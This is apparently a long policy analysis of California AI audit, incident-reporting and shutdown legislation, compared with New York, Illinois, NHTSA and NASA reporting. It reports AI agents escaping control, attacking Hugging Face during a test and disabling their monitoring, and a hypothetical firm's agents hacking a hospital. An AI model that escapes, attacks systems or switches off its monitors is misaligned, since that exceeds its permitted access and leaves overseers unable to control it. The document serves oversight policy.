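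Legislators softened the bill before they passed it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final version mentions only the ban during the audit, so auditors may be able to seek a job with a client as soon as the audit ends. The earlier version would also have required the state to keep certain reports for as long as an auditor stayed enrolled, plus ten years, but the final summary mentions no such rule.

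Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of AB 1405's rules on independence and on giving information to the state. They already answer to the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate if the state finds that an accountant has violated the law. The board has long experience with conflicts of interest but little with AI. Large accounting firms are among the most likely to do the audits that Illinois will require.

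SB 813 covers auditors' expertise as well as their honesty. The statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an independent verification organization as an auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has approved for expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. An applicant must describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has qualified staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending an approval must take account of misleading audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

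An approved organization may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. As in Illinois, the company can still hire someone more lenient next time. Each organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A public registry of AI auditors | State-approved independent verification organizations |
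| Who must take part | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit | Nobody, since auditors apply only if they want the approval |
| Legal deadline for the state | January 1, 2029 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline under Newsom's order | December 1, 2027 | May 1, 2027 |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | No |

SB 813 is unclear about whether a group that tests models but does no compliance work can apply to register. The definition covers only an "AI auditor", meaning someone who conducts covered audits for others. But under another clause, an organization doesn't have to check compliance with state law to register. This suggests that legislators wanted evaluators such as METR to qualify, and the agency could settle the question when it writes its application rules.

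The Senate first passed SB 813 in January 2026, by 31 votes to 7. On August 30 the Assembly passed an amended version by 67 to 6, and the Senate accepted the amendments with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Virginia's law, HB 797, only orders a study of licensing for such organizations.

### What an audit does for a company in court

Audits remain voluntary in California, but SB 813 offers developers a small legal benefit for paying for one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

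Suppose agents running on a model from Northlake, the invented company, break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues Northlake for negligence. The hospital has to show that Northlake failed to take reasonable care. Northlake can tell the jury that an outside auditor examined its controls that spring. The jury may see this as a sign of care, or it may decide that an audit of controls reveals little about whether the agents were safe. But if the auditor had warned that Northlake wasn't monitoring its agents properly and Northlake did nothing, the report could become the hospital's best evidence.

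The 2025 version of the bill would have given developers far more protection. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. The hospital could still have won, but only with enough evidence to overcome the presumption. Legislators deleted the presumption in January 2026, and the Assembly committee's amendments added the weaker clause in July.

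The argument for a strong legal benefit is that few companies will pay for scrutiny that can only hurt them. Hiring an auditor creates the risk of a critical report that the company's opponents could find. Legal protection would offset that risk, and the resulting demand for certification would help auditing firms grow before any state made audits compulsory.

The argument against the presumption is that people injured by AI systems would have a harder time in court because of a certificate from a body that the developer had chosen and paid. Developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, which would give certifiers a reason to be lenient. The presumption would also help developers most in the worst cases, where a certified model had turned out to be dangerous.

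The final clause avoids most of this danger, but it also offers little. Judges generally let a jury hear relevant evidence, so a company could probably have mentioned its audit without SB 813. The clause doesn't require that the company passed the audit or that a state-approved organization carried it out. It is also unclear which standards will count, because legislators dropped the state commission that would have written them. A cautious company lawyer might still advise against an audit, so SB 813 alone is unlikely to create much demand for audits.

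### Newsom's order

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*. It cites the summer's escapes and hacks, and apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to create biological weapons. The order brings forward the approval rules for verification organizations by eight months and the auditor registry by 13 months. It doesn't change the date when registration becomes compulsory, which legislators wrote into AB 1405.

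Newsom also told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and Cal OES, and to report by November 16 on whether these changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

- placing approved verification organizations inside the labs of all large frontier developers, to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file;
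- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organization would keep testing;
- redefining critical safety incidents to include a range of losses of control, including those reported over the summer.

This revived parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, as Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut down a model and a yearly outside audit. Newsom's veto message had asked for regulation based on evidence, and events in the summer of 2026 had provided a good deal of evidence.

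Assessors working inside a lab could watch a test as it happens, question the engineers and notice that a promised safeguard isn't running. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, arrives once a year and mainly reads records. The largest US banks already have examiners who work on site for long periods, but those examiners work for the government, not for a firm the bank has hired.

### What the November report proposes

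The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on November 18, proposes changes on all four points and adds several more. Its advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Rob Reich (Stanford), Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study) and Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins), according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Reich said that the models a frontier developer designs get less oversight than its cafeteria.

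**Baseline standards.** The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones. Under SB 53, each company writes its own. The governor's summary applies the standards to "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which credits the Anadolu Agency, describes them as a duty of major frontier developers. Legislators would have to settle in a bill whether the standards cover small companies.

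**Verification from training to release.** Licensed verification organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures. They would have enough access to companies' models to assess the companies continually as they train, release and run them, and would give regulators unredacted findings. In Illinois, by contrast, a company may send officials the same redacted audit report that it publishes.

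The state could revoke the license of an organization that lost its independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning assessors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assessors assigned by the state would have less reason to fear displeasing a company. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that they can keep working with them.

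A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster for which SB 53 set up a planning group. This is a slightly awkward way to raise money because it makes each audit more expensive. The surcharge would do little harm if the state fixed the amount of auditing, but otherwise it could discourage companies from buying more than the minimum.

Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 leaves out.

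Large developers would have to show that they can shut their models down. If a company refused to contain a dangerous model, state officials could order it to stop. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the company could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger passed. Cal OES would investigate afterward and update its safety guidance.

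Suppose Northlake discovers that agents working on its internal systems have disabled their monitoring, but lets them keep running until they finish an important project. Under SB 53, California could at most receive a report and perhaps sue later, while the proposal would let officials order Northlake to stop the agents that day. The state couldn't order Northlake to turn off the chatbot used by millions of its customers if cutting the agents' access to the internet and other systems were enough.

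**Limits on AI that develops AI.** The state would gain power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues for the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* and says the cap would in practice limit the computing power a company may devote to AI research done by AI systems. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report for including a "ban", but the governor's summary describes a power to set limits, which the state might use lightly or not at all.

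The disclosure would have to come first, because nobody can choose a sensible cap without knowing how much of this work companies already do. Even then, it would be hard to define what the cap covers. An engineer who asks a model to fix an error in training software is using AI to develop AI, and so is a company that leaves thousands of agents to invent and test new training methods. A cap that counted both would restrict ordinary programming. If it counted only work done without human input, companies would be tempted to have a person approve each step without reading it.

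### Which proposals need a new law

Nearly all of the recommendations would require legislation. They are not binding, and California currently has no power to order an emergency shutdown. The state would have to amend SB 53 to shorten the reporting deadline, widen the definition of an incident or protect contractors. State baseline standards, compulsory verification and limits on automated AI research would all place new duties on developers, which an executive order can't do.

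Existing law lets the state begin some of the preparation. The Government Operations Agency can write demanding criteria for verification organizations by May 2027. Those criteria currently concern AI systems "in operation", so legislators would probably have to extend them to models in training. The state could also ask for verification when it buys AI services, as any large customer can. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to use powers like these or call a special session.

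No bill to carry out the report existed by December 5, because legislators could not propose new ones until they returned on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. He said that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The article is based on two of the governor's own announcements, so the praise it reports from advocacy groups is a poor guide to how the legislature will vote.

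When a law takes effect may matter as much as whether it passes. Most California bills take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, so a law passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028. Wiblin argues that AI systems could be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as the summer of 2027, and that any limits must be in place within nine months at most. An urgency clause would let a law take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses.

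### Conflicting standards, scarce expertise and late warnings

TechNet had already criticized SB 813 for adding to a "growing patchwork" of state schemes. It cited a bill in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and warned that companies could face several technically incompatible sets of best practices. The final text addresses much of this criticism. Legislators removed the state's own tier of "advanced" safety standards, told the agency to follow existing professional standards where practicable, and let companies reuse reports prepared for similar requirements. Companies might therefore be able to use an Illinois audit report in California as well.

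The November proposals make the objection stronger again, because compulsory state standards can conflict in a way that voluntary ones can't. If California required one test for biological risk and New York another, a company could run both, at some cost. The two laws would truly conflict only if one state required something the other forbade, which is unlikely for safety tests. Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's plan nationally or treat it as a minimum, and a national standard would be simpler. But no federal standard exists, so for now the objection amounts to an argument for having no standard.

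Doubts about the state's expertise are harder to answer. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a seven-member commission could not understand AI safety in fields as different as medicine, finance and transport. Legislators dropped the commission and gave the work to an agency that must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups provide expertise, but they also let the industry help write the rules for its own auditors.

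The report deals with the shortage partly by having officials decide what level of safety to require and specialist organizations design and run the tests. The state would still need enough people who understand the results, particularly when two assessors disagree or a company says a test is flawed. It would need them most in an emergency, when officials might have a few hours to decide whether the evidence was compelling. New York's slow start in staffing its own AI office is discouraging.

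There is better evidence that outsiders can work inside a lab. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the four firms can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Goodfire's researchers will analyze models at OpenAI during training. If a company can arrange this voluntarily, security and trade secrets don't rule out a legal requirement. But the agreements don't show that there are enough qualified assessors for every large developer, and OpenAI can still choose who comes in and what they examine.

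Anthropic has also moved toward supporting compulsory testing. In 2024 it expected some form of outside testing to become law but thought the details needed years of experiment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, and wanted regulators to block the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards. The company was more guarded about California's report. Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state's 2025 expert group and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see progress on independent evaluation, but he did not endorse the whole plan.

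Even with better staffing, officials could use the shutdown power only against dangers they knew about. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only days later, so even with a 48-hour reporting deadline, California would have received the report after the attack was over. A company also can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, or that the model has placed on someone else's computers. The power would be more useful against a continuing danger, such as a company that keeps running agents it can't control. Assessors inside the labs would also help, because they might notice the trouble before the company chose to report it.

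A company that received such an order would almost certainly go to court, and Wiblin considers a legal challenge a bigger risk to the plan than preemption by Congress. The proposed limits on the order should help the state, since a judge could review it quickly and officials would have to show why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. The rules also avoid the main constitutional objection to disclosure laws such as SB 53, because a duty to pass a test or contain an agent doesn't force a company to publish its opinions. But an order to halt a model could affect users in every state, and courts would examine that burden more closely than the burden of publishing a safety plan.

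### How far California would move beyond disclosure

The September laws regulate auditors and do not change developers' duties. A shorter deadline for incident reports would only speed up disclosure. Compulsory verification would go further than disclosure, but how much further depends on what the assessors check. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, California would have a more intrusive version of the Illinois audit, and a company whose framework promised little could still pass.

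Under state baseline standards, the company would no longer decide how safe its models had to be. This was the central idea of SB 1047 and of New York's original bill, which both forbade the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm. California's report replaces that single vague test with detailed standards that an agency can write and revise. This answers the best objection to the earlier bills, but only partly, because nobody yet knows how to measure every danger the standards would have to cover.

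The governor's summary requires companies to follow the standards and undergo verification, but it does not specify what happens to a model that fails. If the company could release it anyway and pay a $1 million fine, the standards would do little more than put a price on releasing it. Requiring the company to hold the model back until it passed would give California something close to a licensing system for frontier AI. The shutdown power would not fill this gap, because it applies only when the threat is imminent. Whether to impose a fine or ban release is therefore the most important choice legislators will face when they turn the report into a bill.

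## From January 2027: the data these laws will produce

When California's legislators take up the November proposals in 2027, they should have the first official data from SB 53. The law calls for yearly summaries of safety incidents and employees' warnings, starting in January 2027. Most duties under the New York and Illinois laws begin on January 1 of that year. Companies' safety plans and test summaries are public, but most of what they tell the states about incidents and internal use is confidential. The yearly summaries may also cover too few incidents to show whether frontier AI is becoming safer.

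### Who reports what, and to whom

The table draws on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the final RAISE Act in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's text of the Illinois Act.

| Information | Who supplies it | Who sees it | How often | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI frameworks | Large frontier developers | The public | Yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days | California 2026, New York 2027, Illinois 2028 |
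| Transparency reports | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | The public | With each new or substantially modified model | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Large frontier developers | State officials with a need to know | Every three months by default | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 |
| Incident reports | Frontier developers, and any member of the public | State officials, and other public bodies they choose | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 |
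| Employee reports to the state | Covered employees | The attorney general or, in Illinois, also the emergency management agency | At any time | California 2026, Illinois 2027 |
| Summary of incidents | The agency that receives the reports | Governor and legislature | Yearly | California 2027, New York 2028, Illinois by January 2029 |
| Summary of employee reports | California's attorney general | Governor and legislature | Yearly | 2027 |
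| Review of definitions | California's Department of Technology | Legislature | Yearly | By January 1, 2027 |
| Ownership statements | Large frontier developers | State officials, with a public list of filers | Every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois | 2027 |
| Audit summaries and redacted reports | Large frontier developers, from their auditors' findings | The public | Yearly | Illinois 2028 |

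Illinois also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. Researchers could then use a program to compare dozens of models instead of reading hundreds of pages of system cards.

The Department of Technology must finish its first review by January 1. Cal OES and the attorney general must produce their summaries "beginning" on that date, so the first ones could come later in the year. The Cal OES summary should eventually appear on the agency's public list of *Reports to the Legislature*.

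When the department reviews which models and developers the law covers, it must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check if it applies. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which affects the data more. The yearly reports in New York and Illinois can include recommended changes to any part of those states' laws.

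### The summaries of internal-use risk

The internal-use summaries are the only regular information a state receives about models that companies haven't released. They could be valuable, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before the public hears of it. But SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its summaries contain.

Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "internal use" and suggests that the term may refer to updates or modifications of a model. A more natural reading is the company's own work with the model, such as having agents write code. SB 53 elsewhere mentions models that a developer uses "extensively internally" and models that circumvent oversight. It is less clear whether testing counts. OpenAI's models were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face,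 so OpenAI could argue that the risk of such an escape didn't belong in its summaries. The page for the state's reporting portal, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statute and doesn't settle the question.

A company also has to summarize only the assessments it has carried out. Its framework must describe how it assesses internal-use risk, and skipping an assessment promised there would break the law. But if the company commits to one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly summaries could contain nothing new. In California, a company can choose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries by notifying Cal OES in writing, while in New York and Illinois it needs the state's agreement.

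Cal OES's yearly report covers only incidents, so Californians may never learn anything from the internal-use summaries. The yearly reports in New York and Illinois can include any information that officials consider relevant to frontier model safety. For example, New York's office could report, without naming any developers, that most large ones now let agents work overnight without supervision.

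### Public-records exemptions and sharing

Anyone can normally request a California agency's documents under the state's Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and they found that releasing these records could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report about a weakness that a company hasn't fixed. But the exemption has no end date, so the same report can still be withheld five years later, when there is much less reason to do so.

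Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports from public disclosure, along with any auditors' working papers that reach the state. Neither New York's nor Illinois's frontier law exempts ownership statements, so a journalist could request the list of a private developer's major owners, subject to the states' general rules on confidential business information.

California officials may share both incident reports and employee reports with the legislature, the governor and other state or federal bodies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. SB 53 does not require officials to share incident reports, although CalMatters reported that legislators and the governor will receive them.

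California's law lists what officials may share, and internal-use summaries are not on the list. If a summary revealed that a company had stopped the monitoring of its agents that its framework promised, Cal OES would have no express permission to pass the summary to the attorney general, the only official who can sue. New York's law directs its office to consider sending such summaries to the attorney general, and Illinois's law is written as if its attorney general has access to them.

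New York's confidentiality rules don't bind the other governments it may share reports with. California's SB 53 exempts from public disclosure the reports that companies submit to Cal OES, and it isn't clear that a copy of a New York report would qualify. One of California's general exemptions might apply, but the two states would be wise to settle this before exchanging reports.

### What a year without incidents would mean

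A year in which Cal OES receives no incident reports would be only weak evidence that reportable incidents are rare. If these incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year with none is e^−λ, where e is about 2.718. That chance is 37 percent when the average is one incident a year, 14 percent when it is two and 5 percent when it is three. A year with no incidents therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about three a year.

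More data would lower the limit slowly, to about 1.5 incidents a year after two years without an incident and to one every five years after 15. Changes in the rate are just as hard to detect. If a state had three incidents across 2027 and 2028 and the underlying rate stayed the same, there would be a one in eight chance that all three fell in 2028. Many people would conclude from that pattern that the danger had grown.

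The real uncertainty is greater, because neither assumption is realistic. Companies run more agents every year, so the rate is unlikely to be constant. Escapes can also come in clusters, since a weakness in widely used software may let agents out at several companies in the same week.

The narrow legal definition of an incident is a bigger problem than small numbers. If only one loss of control in 40 met the definition, a year with no reported incidents would be compatible with about 120 losses of control. If one in 400 did, it would be compatible with about 1,200. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, so the official count puts no useful upper limit on how often developers lose control of their models. OpenAI alone told California's attorney general of more than 80 cases.

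The first summary should cover 2026, and Cal OES has to review every report that a developer files. If the summary counts no reports, that would be strong evidence that no company had treated that summer's escapes as critical safety incidents. Legislators would then know that the definition, or the companies' reading of it, had excluded the best-known AI safety failures of the year.

### Why anonymity fails with so few companies

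SB 53 requires the yearly summaries to be "anonymized and aggregated". Readers may still be able to identify the companies involved, because only a handful develop frontier models and the public already knows a lot about each of them. Hospital statistics are easier to anonymize because they cover thousands of patients.

If Cal OES wrote in a summary that a large developer's agents escaped during a hacking test and attacked a platform for sharing models, informed readers would recognize OpenAI. If Cal OES removed the platform and the type of test, readers might still identify the company from the month. If it also removed the month, readers would learn only that a developer lost control of a model, which wouldn't help anyone prevent the next escape.

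Totals can also reveal how many incidents a single company reported. If only two companies reported incidents, each could subtract its own reports from the total and learn its rival's number. Statistical agencies withhold small counts to prevent this. Medicare's data rules, for example, forbid publishing any count from 1 to 10. Under the same rule, California might have to leave most of its incident table blank for years.

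The summary of employee reports has the same problem, but the stakes are higher because an employee who is recognizable from a description could lose their job. The attorney general is right to leave out identifying details. The case for anonymity is weaker for companies, especially when they have already described an incident publicly.

### How other industries report failures

Two US systems have dealt with similar problems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976.

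| | SB 53 | Automated vehicles | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers, by law | 106 named companies, by federal order | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, voluntarily |
| What they report | Injuries, catastrophes and some deception by models | Crashes, including many with only minor damage | Any unsafe event or hazard, including near misses |
| Reports a year | Unknown | About 9,600 expected | 106,087 in 2023 |
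| What the public sees | Yearly anonymized summary | Monthly data on individual crashes, with companies' names | Searchable database without names |
| Protection for those who report | Confidentiality, but none from penalties | Companies can ask to keep three data fields confidential | No penalty for most unintentional violations |

**Vehicles.** NHTSA requires companies to report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends anyone to a hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. For vehicles that drive themselves, companies must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle has to be towed. They must report most lesser crashes monthly, including any with more than $1,000 in expected damage or in which the automated vehicle hit something, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

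Detailed reports of small crashes can reveal causes that a yearly total would hide. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. In 94 percent of the 303 sideswipes between light vehicles traveling in the same direction, the other vehicle struck the automated one. Some crashes happened when a passenger opened a door into passing traffic. In others, vehicles drove into debris or a chain hanging across a parking lot. Engineers can use findings like these to improve where a car stops or what its sensors detect.

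The numbers are much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive them. Light-vehicle crashes in Espeland's data rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, but the vehicles also drove more miles. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more. Similarly, an AI developer that noticed all 12 of its losses of control would look worse than one that noticed only 10 of its 40.

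NHTSA has also narrowed its rules. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that under the version in force since June 2025, a company doesn't have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its automated car and causes less than $1,000 in damage, unless the crash had more serious consequences. For cars with driver assistance, which need an attentive driver, companies no longer have to report a crash merely because the car was towed away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized that change and argued that NHTSA should have strengthened its data instead. NHTSA replied to critics in 2026 that minor "fender benders" rarely gave it useful information, and it declined to add near misses because of the burden on companies.

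**Aviation.** NASA's system relies on reports of near misses. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They can call the sender, and they warn the responsible organization if they find a hazard. After one warning about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X". By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

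The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to receive safety reports because it recognized that pilots wouldn't trust a system run by the agency that could suspend their licenses for breaking its rules, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA removes names and companies from each report, returns the identifying strip to the sender and destroys the original. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

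The FAA waives penalties for people who promptly report honest mistakes, unless the case involves a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, or the person has an FAA violation on record from the previous five years. The system therefore rewards people for reporting near misses. Its main weakness is that NASA doesn't verify the reports. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean only that more people are willing to send them.

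### Changes worth making, and what they would cost

The strongest lesson from the vehicle system is to define incidents by facts that a company can check quickly. NHTSA uses a broad and objective definition of a crash so that companies make few judgment calls. An AI company can usually determine from access logs whether an agent entered an outside system or switched off its monitoring, but lawyers could argue for months about whether a model was "deceptive".

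Companies could afford the extra reports. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours of work. If six AI companies each filed 80 reports a year, and each report took 20 hours, they would need about 9,600 hours in total, or roughly five full-time employees. The state could find its own costs harder to cover, because it would need experts to read the reports. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, but SB 53 has no such fee. NHTSA's experience is also a reason to start with a low threshold and raise it later, since the agency learned which crashes were uninformative by reading thousands of reports.

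The deadline should start when a company first receives credible information, verified or not. NHTSA's rule goes further, covering bare allegations, including those in news stories and lawsuits. Early reports will contain mistakes, so companies should have to correct them, which SB 53 leaves optional. Requiring corrections would probably add little work, since NHTSA expects updates to only 4 percent of its five-day reports on self-driving vehicles and 9 percent of those on driver assistance.

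A developer that had no incidents in a quarter should also have to say so. NHTSA dropped a similar monthly requirement in 2025 to reduce the work for more than 100 companies. A handful of AI developers could meet this one with very little work by adding a line to their internal-use summaries. Officials would then know that a company with no incidents to report had at least considered the question, and a false answer would be easier to punish than an omission.

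Each count also needs a measure of how much the company used its agents, which NHTSA's data lack. Ten losses of control in a million hours of agents' work is a quarter of the rate of four in 100,000 hours, even though the count is higher. Companies would have to agree on how to count an hour when one agent starts 50 others. Total hours would also reveal a lot about the companies' research, so only regulators should receive them.

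Instead of keeping companies anonymous, California could publish each serious incident with the company's name once the company has fixed the weakness or after 90 days. NHTSA tells companies in advance that it will publish most of what they report. Publication gives a company more reason to argue that an event doesn't qualify, so it should come with an objective definition of what does, which leaves less room to argue.

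NHTSA can compare companies' reports with police records, news stories and customers' complaints. But if an AI agent disables a monitor on a company's own network, nobody outside the company sees it. Auditors should check a sample of the company's internal logs against the incidents it reported. This would make audits longer and give auditors access to more sensitive records, but without it a state could not easily tell whether a company that reported few incidents had few or left some out.

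If California waived penalties for near misses, it would need a separate channel for reporting them. Cal OES would be a poor choice to run it, because it can pass incident reports to other state agencies, including ones that might act against the company. A university or another body with no power to punish would be more credible, but it would need qualified analysts. NASA employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics to review aviation safety reports, but people with similar experience in AI can earn far more at the companies they would be studying.

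California couldn't copy the FAA's requirement of five years without a violation. That rule excludes only a few of a very large number of pilots, but in AI a single fine could exclude one of the half-dozen companies whose near misses matter most. The state would have to let a company that had recently broken the law avoid a penalty for its next honest mistake, provided the company reported it promptly and nobody was hurt.
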